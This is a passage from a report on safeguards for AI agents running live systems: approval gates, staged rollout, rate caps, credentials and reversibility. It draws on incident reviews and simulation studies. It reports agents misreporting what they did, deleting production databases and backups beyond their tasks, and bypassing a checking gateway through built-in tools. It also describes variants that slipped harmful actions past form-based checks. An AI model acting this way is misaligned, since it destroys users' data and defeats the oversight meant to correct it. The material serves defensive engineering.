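*effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it*

A program checks for harm by inspecting the files, databases and accounts at the end, because agents often misreport what they did. If the two versions differ only in the hazard, a badly worded task or a careless model cannot explain the difference in harm, since both versions have the same task and model.

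Wang and colleagues ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each version. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the simulations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models only 2%. This suggests that a company can usually reduce harm more by changing the agent's surroundings than by switching to another of these models. The rates do not apply to everyday work, because every simulation is based on a reported incident.

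People who approve actions based on the agent's explanation may miss hazards. Wang and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from two of the five models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. If such an agent had written an approval request, it would have described an ordinary step like running the tests, and the approver would have had no reason to refuse.

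Wang and colleagues then tried to make the hazard visible. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 simulations it had failed most often and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | about 2–62% |
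| User's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Task names a safe way to do the job | 17–60% |

In the Replit simulation, the most effective note told the agent that the tests would delete the production database. With notes of this kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. Interrupting the agent with a neutral note of the same length had almost no effect.

The same sentence in an approval request would plausibly help a human reviewer too, though Wang and colleagues tested it only on models. The researchers could write it because they had read the incident report and knew the hazard. A company can write such notes only for hazards it already knows about, such as a shared database.

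### Simulated approval and tired approvers

About half the simulations also ran with one or more defenses taken from the incident reports or from the vendors' fixes. Some are automatic approvers, such as a list of allowed commands or a spending limit. Others track where data came from or wait for a simulated user to confirm. For many of the defenses, Wang and colleagues also wrote a variant that put the same harmful action in a different form to try to get it past the defense.

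| Defense | Harmful sessions, five models together | Harmful sessions with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or an AI monitor | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Automatic checks on tools and commands | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

Automatic checks avoid fatigue, but they fail when they examine the form of an action instead of its effect. One check searched outgoing messages for account balances but did not read attachments, so a variant of the request asked for the balances as an attachment. A good check can still verify a tool at every call, which people rarely manage. In another simulation, a tool from an outside supplier changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software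 compared a fingerprint of the tool's description at each call.

The perfect result for confirmation is an upper limit on what human approval could achieve. The simulated user read every request, was never in a hurry, knew exactly what the task covered, and approved only actions requested in the task. If a real person paid attention to only half of the requests, about half of the harm that confirmation prevents would return.

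With three runs of each set-up per model, the 135 sessions (27 for each model) would cover only nine set-ups. At the overall harm rates of 18% to 33%, we would expect roughly five to nine harmful sessions per model without confirmation, so the zeros suggest that confirmation has a real effect. But the set-ups with confirmation were not a random sample, because the defenses were ones that the reports or the vendors had proposed.

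Paying closer attention would not help a reviewer catch a harmful action that the task called for. Wang and colleagues reran the harmful step in 208 sessions, and in 63 of them, removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. A user who approves whatever the task asked for would probably have approved many of those steps. Confirmation may have done so well partly because its nine set-ups contained harm that clearly fell outside the task, such as a payment that nobody had ordered.

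OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defense (94 of 234), perhaps because the agent kept waiting or the user declined a necessary step. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. These comparisons mix different simulations, so they don't measure the effect of confirmation precisely.

### What gates do well

Human approval works best when the request itself contains evidence of the mistake. For example, an approver can catch a wrong database, recipient or amount if the request displays it in terms they understand. An approver of the $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer might have missed the mistake if shown only the number of tokens, but would very probably have refused if shown the value in dollars. Wrong targets were the most common cause of harm that Wang and colleagues found in ordinary use.

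Gates are also good at stopping actions that nobody authorized, because the approver only has to compare the proposed action with the task or the rule. This takes much less expertise than predicting what a complicated change will do. A gate works only if software outside the model enforces the wait, because a written request, like the one from the Gemini CLI user whose notes were deleted, cannot enforce it.

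Rare, irreversible steps justify a gate even when the reviewer misses many mistakes. Suppose 1 in 200 database deletions is a mistake that costs $1 million, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Each review then avoids $2,500 of harm on average. If restarts have the same error and catch rates but each mistake costs $500, a review avoids $1.25 on average, which is less than the cost of the time spent reading the request. Reviewers are also less likely to tire of requests they rarely see. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that a person approve destructive commands and payments.

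Approval also provides accountability, even when the reviewer catches nothing. Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no individual controls the whole process. Amazon's reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would at least have made a senior engineer accountable for each one. But an approver can fairly be held accountable only for what the request showed, so the record should preserve the exact command, the target and any warnings on the screen.

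## Staged rollout

A staged rollout shows what a change does to a small part of the system, which an approver can only predict. It can catch faults that no approval request would have revealed, provided the damage appears while the change is still confined to that part. In the loan service example, the rollout didn't catch the fault because the first documents disappeared after 30 hours, long after the canaries had passed.

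### From a first slice to the whole system

The team first chooses a slice of the system, such as a few servers, one region or a group of customers. The slice should be small but resemble the rest. In *Gandalf* (2020), Li, Cheng and colleagues describe how Microsoft does this for Azure's infrastructure. A change goes through test, canary and pilot environments, then a lightly used region and a busier one, then one region from each pair, and finally the other. Many of the faults they caught were incompatibilities, where a change worked on the newest hardware and software but failed on older machines. A first slice made up only of new machines would miss these.

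The pipeline, the software that carries out the rollout, applies the change to the slice and waits. Klein and colleagues explain that some services need this "soak" time because errors have to build up before a test can detect them. These services also block other rollouts during the wait, so that engineers know which change to blame if something breaks.

The pipeline then compares the slice with an unchanged part of the system over the same period. Comparing it with the day before could mislead, since Azure has more failed requests on weekdays because customers make more requests. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, recommends splitting error counts by software version. Otherwise, a fault that affects few requests may not show up until most servers have the new version.

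If the slice looks healthy, the pipeline extends the change to a larger slice; otherwise it halts or rolls the change back. Hilton reports that Google's teams roll back first and investigate afterwards, because a hurried fix often fails or makes the problem worse.

### How much traffic it takes to see a fault

A simple formula shows why a small first slice helps:

*expected harm = chance that the change is faulty × share of users exposed × time until the rollout stops*

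Suppose 1.6% of changes are faulty, as at the FCA's sample firms. Suppose also that a faulty change takes the whole service down for everyone who has it, and that engineers need 30 minutes to notice and undo it. Releasing to everyone at once then causes an average of 29 seconds of full outage per change, while releasing to 1% of users causes the equivalent of 0.3 seconds.

This assumes that engineers notice the fault equally fast in both cases. For subtler faults they often don't, because a small slice handles fewer requests. If a fault hits a share *p* of requests, and the slice has handled *n* requests, then:

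*chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A fault that affects 0.1% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 requests. A service that receives 100 requests a second handles that many in 30 seconds if every server has the change, in 50 minutes if 1% of servers have it, and in more than eight hours if 0.1% have it.

About three of those 3,000 requests fail, whatever the size of the slice. A smaller slice reduces the harm done afterwards, while people diagnose the fault and undo the change. If that takes half an hour, about 180 more requests fail after a full release, but only about 2 with a 1% slice. Staging therefore helps most when people react slowly, or when the damage remains after the rollback.

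The formula also assumes that a single failure is enough to reveal the fault, but some requests fail even without it. If the background error rate is 0.1%, 3,000 requests produce about three failures without the fault and six with it. About one healthy slice in twelve would show six or more failures by chance. The table gives the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of detecting the same fault while wrongly halting no more than about 5% of healthy changes.

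| Background error rate | Requests needed in the slice | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 16,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 1% | about 112,000 | 31 hours |

These figures assume that a large unchanged group has already established the background rate. If that group is only as big as the slice, the last two numbers roughly double. A 5% false alarm rate is also too high for a large company. Li and colleagues report more than 300 deployments a day at Azure, where that rate would cause at least 15 needless halts a day.

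The formula treats every request as equally likely to fail, but many faults affect only customers with a particular setting. If the slice includes none of those customers, sending it more traffic won't reveal the fault.

### Software that judges the rollout

Companies automated the comparison because people did it inconsistently. Netflix (2015) complained of "squishy" decisions, in which an engineer thinks a graph looks odd and nobody can check the judgment. Three years later, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, a tool that compares metrics the user chooses and gives the canary a single score, according to SiliconANGLE (2018).

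Li and colleagues published unusually detailed results for Gandalf, the system that monitors infrastructure rollouts at Azure. Gandalf first looks for fault counts more than four standard deviations from a forecast based on the previous 30 days. It then has to identify the rollout responsible, because about 45% of Azure's clusters receive several in a day. Each fault counts as a vote for the changes that reached the machine before it and against those that arrived later. Votes count for more when the fault soon follows the change. Gandalf also checks what share of the machines with the fault had received the change. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the rollout.

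Gandalf does this at two speeds. A fast analysis takes about five minutes and covers the hour before and after each deployment. A slower one takes about three hours and covers 30 days, because some faults appear late. Li and colleagues report one that Gandalf detected more than 32 hours after deployment.

During eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software that runs alongside customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, which implies about 13 false alarms. The paper reports 100% recall, but this means only that no bad rollout caused a high-severity outage. Smaller faults could have gone undetected.

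Gandalf evaluated over 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure itself. It stopped 39 deployments, two of them wrongly, and missed two faulty ones, so it caught 37 of 39 faulty deployments, or about 95%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of approved deployments that were sound.

These are Microsoft's results for its own tool, and they are old. Still, almost every rollout that Gandalf stopped was faulty, whereas the most precise risk-scoring model at ING flagged about 20 changes for every harmful one. The two companies' data aren't directly comparable, but a bad change is plausibly much easier to recognize from its effects than from its ticket.

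Gandalf stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before the stage that Microsoft calls production. Some customers were still exposed to them, because the earlier pilot regions serve customers too. Gandalf also replaced much of the emailing and manual approval between teams with automation, and more than halved the time needed to deploy a change everywhere.

### CrowdStrike and Google Cloud: data that skipped the stages

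A pipeline can only catch bad changes that go through it. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million computers with a configuration file that had passed its checks.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor, the program on customers' machines, in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent out the files that describe new attack patterns without stages so that it could respond quickly to threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), staff trusted the July file because an automatic validator had passed it, and because a stress test and four earlier releases of the same type had gone well.

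The validator checked files on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. The test files and earlier releases had accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the sensor had never read it. The July file required a specific value there, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing twenty-first value. The crash occurred at the next system message of a common type, so releasing the file to a few thousand computers first would very probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

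CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the machines that had not yet received it. The harm in such a case depends more on how many machines receive the bad version than on how long it stays available. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a new process in which each file goes to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when and where to accept these files.

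Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with a data change that spread faster than code changes do. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a new quota check on 29 May to the program that authorizes requests to its cloud services. Google rolled out the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a type of policy that did not yet exist. Two weeks later, somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. It is unclear whether anyone had approved it. The database copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every region.

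Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the check within 40, though full recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google concluded in its report that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. A feature flag is a switch that turns on new code separately from its release, for example in one region at a time. Klein and colleagues had described this method at Google in 2014. After the outage, Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to spread globally copied data gradually.

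### Azure Front Door: a fault that passed every stage

Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which carries customers' web traffic through more than 200 sites, rolled out customers' configuration changes in stages. This staged rollout failed twice in October 2025, for different reasons, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025).

On 9 October, the protection system had correctly blocked incompatible data that a customer's change produced. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which bypassed the protection and let the data spread beyond the canary sites. Availability dropped for about 6% of Europe and 16% of Africa.

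On 29 October, customers' changes, processed by two different versions of Microsoft's software, again produced incompatible data. This time nobody had bypassed a safeguard. In its first review, quoted by InfoQ (2025), Microsoft blamed a failure of the protection mechanisms. Tiwari and colleagues explain more precisely that every health check passed because the crash came later, when servers cleared old configurations from memory. By then the rollout had reached all sites and saved the bad configuration as the "last known good" version, the copy meant for automatic rollback. Crashed servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

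The stages were also short. Microsoft took two to three weeks to roll out new software for the service, but customers' settings rolled out worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, which Tiwari and colleagues call the industry norm. After the outage, Microsoft added stages and longer waits, which extended the settings rollout to about 45 minutes. Servers now finish all processing of a configuration before they report success, so a bad one should show up within 10 seconds at each stage. Staff can no longer bypass the pipeline, even for cleanup work. Microsoft also planned to test every configuration in an isolated process on each server first, and then to shorten the rollout again.

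### Cloudflare: two outages in three weeks

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions that engineers were rolling out gradually. The change made a query return duplicate rows. That query ran every five minutes to build a file used to recognize bots, and another system sent the file to the entire network. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries, and the programs that read it crashed.

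Staging the permission change made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. They took about three hours to restore most traffic. Health checks on the database alone would probably have missed the problem, since the database was returning accurate results.

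On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off. They considered this harmless and used a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), they followed the standard procedure, so the change probably complied with policy. But nobody had used this off switch on this type of rule before, and it exposed a bug that was many years old. For about 25 minutes, the bug affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare had been reviewing the configuration system since the November outage but had not finished replacing it.

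Cloudflare completed its repair program in 2026. A new tool, Snapstone, releases configuration gradually, watches the results and rolls back automatically. Servers keep the old file if they can't read the new one, and some services get each update first on the copies that serve non-paying customers. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, but it has published no catch rate like Gandalf's. It also says internal configuration changes are released gradually "in most cases", so some presumably still skip that process. Releases are still frequent with staging, and one service started more than 50 deployments in a week.

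### Where staging doesn't help

Some faults take longer to appear than any normal wait. In one incident from Sillito and Kutomi, a deployment increased logging, which eventually filled the disks. In another, a deployment slowly increased the number of requests that missed the cache. A longer wait would catch more of these faults, but it would also delay urgent fixes, such as the one Cloudflare was making in December.

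Slow rollouts can cause failures of their own, because old and new versions have to work together for longer. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 2022 payments outage at Google. Engineers removed a database field after deleting every use of it from the code, but one part of the system updated so slowly that it was still using the field.

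Starting with a small slice of users also gives little protection if they share the changed component with everyone else. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted Google's Gemini models for nearly two hours (Google Cloud, 2026). All the models relied on the same filtering service, so updating one model at a time would not have contained a fault in the filter. Google would have needed to run separate copies of the filter and change only one.

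A single irreversible command can't usefully be staged, because deleting 1% of a database first doesn't make sense if the deletion itself is the mistake. Staging is possible for a long series of similar commands, as another Cloudflare outage shows. On 20 February 2026, an automated task was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The task left a value blank in its request, and the server returned every customer's address blocks instead of only those awaiting deletion (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

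The task was part of Cloudflare's repair program to replace risky manual work with safe automation. It worked through the list one block at a time and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. The slow pace limited the damage, but nothing in the task checked whether customers were still reachable. Pausing for that check after the first ten deletions would probably have prevented most of the withdrawals.

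### How an operations agent should use the pipeline

An AI agent that runs commands on live systems could easily repeat this failure. It should instead submit each change to the deployment pipeline, which applies it in stages. For a restart, the pipeline would restart one copy of the service first. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change the live system any other way, because it could ignore a written instruction to use the pipeline. Azure's outage of 9 October shows that even expert staff may bypass a safeguard when trying to clear a blockage.

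The agent also has to wait for results. Microsoft's example agent treated its memory problem as solved right after the restart, although memory had previously taken two hours to fill. An agent should end its session after submitting a change and resume when the pipeline returns a result. In the meantime, it should not start another change to the same service.

Staged rollout limits how many changes an agent can make. If each rollout takes 45 minutes and a service accepts one at a time, it can receive at most 32 changes a day. Combining changes into one rollout would raise that limit but bring back the risks of large releases. Splitting the service into parts that can change independently is usually better.

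Emergencies can justify shortening the stages of a rollout, but rarely skipping them. On 5 December, Cloudflare's change reached full impact within about a minute, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes. A five-minute canary stage would probably have caught the fault while delaying an urgent repair only slightly.

The agent should not judge its own rollout. Li and colleagues describe a team at Microsoft that dismissed Gandalf's order to stop because past experience suggested that its update hadn't caused the failures. The release manager asked to bypass the order. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage, and the team then found that its update was the cause. An agent could make the same mistake with more confidence, since the agents Wang and colleagues tested often misreported what they had done.

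Somebody other than the agent should therefore choose the metrics, the thresholds and the unchanged comparison group before the rollout starts. The agent can still explain an odd measurement or ask for a halt. It can also safely be allowed to stop its own rollout, but only the pipeline or a person outside the team should be able to restart it.

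## Limits on how much one action can affect

Reviewers and pipelines can stop a bad change only if they detect that it is bad. Restricting how much one action can affect limits the damage even when they miss it. If a tool can restart at most 20 servers a minute, that limit applies whether the restart is sensible, mistyped or based on an agent's misunderstanding.

### The bound

When an action spreads through a system item by item, a simple bound applies:

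*damage ≤ rate cap × time to detection, up to the size of the partition*

A partition is a section of the system that the action cannot leave. Time to detection ends when the action stops, which may be after the first alarm.

Suppose a company has 2,000 servers, its tool can change 20 of them a minute, and an alarm halts the tool after six minutes. A bad change then reaches at most 120 servers, or 6% of them. If the alarm only notifies an engineer, who needs ten more minutes to halt the tool, the change can reach 320. With no alarm, it reaches all 2,000 in 100 minutes, unless the company confines each change to a partition of, say, 500 servers.

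Cloudflare's faulty cleanup task of February 2026 withdrew about 22 address blocks a minute, close to the cap in this example, but it ran for 50 minutes. An automatic halt after six minutes would have limited the loss to about 130 blocks instead of 1,100.

The bound limits the number of items affected, but some items matter more than others. A large service may lose 120 hosts without anyone noticing, but a small, essential service could run entirely on those 120. Companies therefore combine several kinds of limit.

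| Limit | Where to enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The database, operating system or cloud permission service | The credential also reaches the backups, or the agent can obtain a stronger one |
| Separate test and production environments | Separate accounts, networks and passwords | The test environment contains a production password |
| Partitions | Separate servers, data and control software | All partitions depend on one shared component |
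| Caps per action and per minute | A gateway that every change must pass through | Nobody notices the damage, or each agent has its own allowance |
| Capacity floors | The same gateway, using a live count of healthy machines | The count or the minimum is wrong |
| Locks against simultaneous changes | The system being changed, at each write | A slow process keeps writing after its turn has passed |
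| Spending limits | The purchasing system, before the order | The harmful action is free |

A spending limit would have helped the developer whose agent chose a needlessly expensive database, but it would not have saved anyone's data, because deleting a database costs nothing.

### Amazon S3, February 2017

Amazon's storage service S3 failed in one region because a tool had neither a strict enough cap on how much capacity it could remove nor a floor on how much had to remain. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorized engineer was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing, but entered one input incorrectly, and the tool removed more servers than intended. The extra servers supported two other subsystems, one that tracks the location of every stored object and one that allocates space for new objects.

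Both subsystems needed a full restart. AWS had not completely restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since. Customers could not read their files for almost three hours, and full recovery took more than four.

AWS concluded that the tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It slowed the tool down and added a limit that stops it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity. A second person reading the command might have noticed the wrong input, but the limit works even if nobody does. It also protects against a correctly typed command based on a wrong server list.

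### Evidence from Google's networks

The best evidence on caps and floors comes from CAPA, the system that controls changes to Google's datacenter networks. Before changing any equipment, an engineer or program generally has to "drain" it by moving its traffic elsewhere. CAPA allows the drain only if the remaining equipment can carry the load. Most parts of the network have four independent sections and need three, so once one is drained, a request to drain another has to wait. CAPA also counts broken hardware as missing capacity, and it limits how many networks can undergo the same kind of operation at once.

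In one case, a bug changed the planned configuration of every datacenter network in the world, and automation immediately tried to apply the changes. CAPA let only a few of the operations start, all on drained equipment, and the growing backlog set off an alert.

Liu and colleagues reviewed the serious outages that operations had triggered from 2018 to 2022 and judged that CAPA prevented or reduced 84% of them, or would have if fully in place. Rate limits combined with monitoring and an automatic stop applied to 74%, the capacity floor to 47%, and isolation between partitions to 11%. Liu and colleagues designed the system and made these judgments in hindsight. Some rate limiting was already in place during most of these outages, so rate limits alone were evidently not enough.

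Relative to the size of the network, operations caused 73% fewer serious incidents in 2022 than in 2018, and their total duration fell by 82%. Google had no comparison group, but CAPA was its main investment in reliability over the period.

Someone once recorded the wrong datacenter for some new racks, and automation then decommissioned many live switches. The programs that measured packet loss ran on machines behind those switches and were shut down with them, so no alarm went off. Liu and colleagues say a rate limit would not have stopped this. The time to detection in the bound had become unlimited. On another occasion, technicians unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic, which no software limit could have prevented.

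Microsoft's Azure networking group applies similar limits to AI agents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that lock a device before changing it, and a safety layer that checks whether enough spare equipment remains. The system blocks any action over a set blast radius and refers it to a person. Malik reports that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but doesn't say how many actions the agents took.

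### Credentials, environments and ways around them

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues that an agent's blast radius depends on what its credentials, network routes and tools can reach, and that a warning in the prompt does not reduce it. Jarmak cites a practitioner's spring 2026 report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The same credentials gave it access to the backups, which could not be recovered.

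Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, with a short-lived permission for each specific change. But cutting read access too far is risky, since one organization found that agents with too little visibility made decisions from partial information. A company should test that a credential blocks the forbidden action and allows the permitted one.

A permission can also restrict the values an agent passes to a tool. In an example from *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a role can look up network equipment only in three named data centers.

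Separate environments also protect against running a command in the wrong place. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster without users but shuts it down in a live one, because of a typo or the wrong terminal window. If the credential for the cluster without users doesn't work on the live one, the command fails harmlessly.

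These limits work only if the agent has no way around them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that checks each tool call on a separate machine. When two agent products kept their own built-in tools for running commands and editing files, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. Google prevents this kind of bypass by configuring servers to accept administrative commands only from a proxy, except in emergencies. It estimates that its wider program of removing direct human access could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. That is far below CAPA's 84%, partly because the CAPA figure covers only outages that operations triggered.

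### Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025

A lock can fail even when every process follows its instructions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the database service's failure to a latent defect in automation and mentions no new human change. The automation presumably ran under standing approval, so nobody had a new request to review.

One program kept producing plans for where to send DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program independently applied those plans to DNS, which computers use to look up a service's address. Each copy checked once, before applying its plan, that the plan was newer than the one in use.

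On 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. While it was still working, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was by then out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The cleanup then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

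The copies had a kind of lock that kept two of them from updating the same address at once, but it did not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. Jarmak explains that being assigned a job should not by itself give a process the right to write. The system being changed should check a version number at every write and reject writes with an outdated number, which would have stopped the old plan. A floor that blocked any change leaving the service with no addresses would probably have prevented the outage too.

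DynamoDB was down for almost three hours, but other Amazon services had problems until the following afternoon. In one of them, faulty health checks removed working servers from use. AWS promised a "velocity control" to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over servers, can remove in this way. Such a cap protects only the tools that have it. AWS had added a similar one to the S3 tool eight years earlier and said then that it was auditing its other tools.

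Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and this contained the failure fairly well. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Amazon's data warehouse could not log in from any region, because its software relied on a login service in the failed region. Similarly, during the S3 outage, AWS could not update its public status page for two hours because the page's control panel depended on S3.

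AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares smaller partitions inside a region, which Amazon calls cells, to the watertight compartments of a ship. Failures can spread between these partitions too, through components they share. In 2019, a single Google job controller managed several network sections that were supposed to be independent, and one reconfiguration disabled the network control software in many zones.

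### Mandate and authority

An agent may have far more power than its task requires without causing any incident. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, argue that security teams should treat this excess power as a vulnerability. (A CVE is the public identifier of a flaw in a software product, but here every product may be working as designed.) They define an agent's mandate as what it is supposed to do, based on instructions, tickets and policies, and its effective authority as everything it can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, except what the controls reliably block.

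In their field example, three developers had turned off approval for their agents' individual commands because the approval requests slowed them down. The agents' working environments also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran commands that deleted tables in production. Both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. A review found that the commands were authorized and that no production data was lost, so the organization recorded no incident.

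The setup could not distinguish a temporary table from a critical one. An alert on table deletions would not fix this, because an agent might use the same access differently in its next task. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary write permission when a task needs it, and a separate authorization before any command that alters a production database's structure. The team should then retest every affected setup, because the absence of further deletions would not show that the changes worked.

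One could object that human database administrators have always had more authority than any single task requires, and Salomon and colleagues concede that excessive permission is an old problem. They argue that an agent is more likely to use the extra authority because it chooses its own commands and adapts when something fails. They give no data on this, and their example can't show how common setups like it are. They also work for a company that sells security products for coding agents.

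The definition is broad enough to cover many coding agents with production access, and it comes with no validated way to rank the results. Still, the example shows that incident counts can miss dangerous setups. The two deletions would not appear in any estimate of the authorized share, although the same setup could have destroyed a critical table. The excessive permissions behind the Kiro outage at Amazon became public only after the damage.

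### Many agents, one mistake

Limits on single actions do little when the actions add up. An agent that may delete at most 20 records per call can delete 500 in 25 calls. *RATION* (2026) therefore distinguishes a limit on each action from a limit on the total across calls.

The limit must also apply to all agents combined. If 50 agents may each change 20 hosts a minute, together they can change all 2,000 hosts in two minutes, well before the alarm in the earlier example. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a smaller case in which an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. To prevent a double purchase, the system must check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step. A repeated request also needs the same identifier as the original, so that the system doesn't carry it out again if the first request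 succeeded and only the reply was lost.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a shared ledger that adds up the irreversible loss from each action and refuses actions once the total reaches a limit. In its evaluation, checking each action separately let the total exceed the limit by a factor of 2.4, while the ledger kept it within the limit.

Shared limits matter most when agents make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of misreading a certain alert. The chance that all 50 misread it is practically zero if their errors are independent, but 1% if a shared flaw makes them all fail together. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but only a company whose agents share the flaw risks losing everything at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between agents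 on the same base model near one, which is close to the shared-flaw case.

That is probably too high for most mistakes, but using different models may not help much. In the ROGUE-AI simulations, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. Agents facing the same hazard would therefore tend to fail together, whichever company built them.

Shared credentials make agents' actions harder to control. Aembit's survey report *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that 43% of organizations use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. About two thirds could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Revoking a misbehaving agent's shared credential also stops the other agents that use it.

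A cap on the shared credential would at least limit the whole group, but *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires only a limit for each combination of credential and network address. Fifty agents using one credential from 50 addresses would get 50 allowances, unless the company adds the broader quotas that the specification leaves optional.

### What limits cost in an emergency

Limits slow down good changes as much as bad ones. At 20 hosts a minute, an urgent security fix takes 100 minutes to reach all 2,000 hosts. Limits can also reduce how many ordinary tasks agents complete. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested a system that restricts what agents may do and combine, and gives them cumulative budgets that carry over to any agents they delegate to. The agents' completion rate on a standard benchmark fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other.

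Some limits block repairs. In one Google outage, engineers needed to restart faulty switches, but the software that drains traffic had stopped responding to changes. They had to find an emergency override to restart the switches without draining traffic first. For such cases, Google keeps "breakglass" tools that don't depend on the systems that may have failed. Because people rarely use them, they may contain undiscovered bugs, so Google tests them regularly on a small scale.

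Removing every limit during an outage can make it worse. After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages Amazon's rental servers tried to re-register all its machines. Requests timed out and rejoined the queue faster than the system could finish them, and engineers had to restrict incoming work before it could recover. Some customers then saw "request limit exceeded" errors for hours, and AWS did not lift the last restrictions until the early afternoon. Walcer and colleagues describe a 2016 YouTube outage in which an emergency measure to reduce load caused a chain of further failures. They advise matching the risk of a repair to the severity of the outage, and accept that people may knowingly bypass normal procedures when everything is already broken.

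A reasonable compromise is to let a person, but not the agent, raise one cap for one action and a short time, while the capacity floors and partitions stay in force. Raising the cap from 20 to 200 hosts a minute would deliver the security fix in 10 minutes, but a faulty fix would reach up to 1,200 hosts instead of 120 if the alarm still took six minutes. If the company had confined the rollout to one partition, the fix would reach at most 500.

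## Reversibility requirements

Even with a cap of 20 servers a minute and an alarm after six minutes, a team may have up to 120 servers to repair. The repair could take two minutes or two weeks, depending on how reversible the action is. Reversibility is too often recorded as a yes or a no. A database marked "yes" may take ten hours to restore after it is deleted, and the last day's orders may still be lost.

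### Four classes instead of one label

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition, but the other two may still be unmet.

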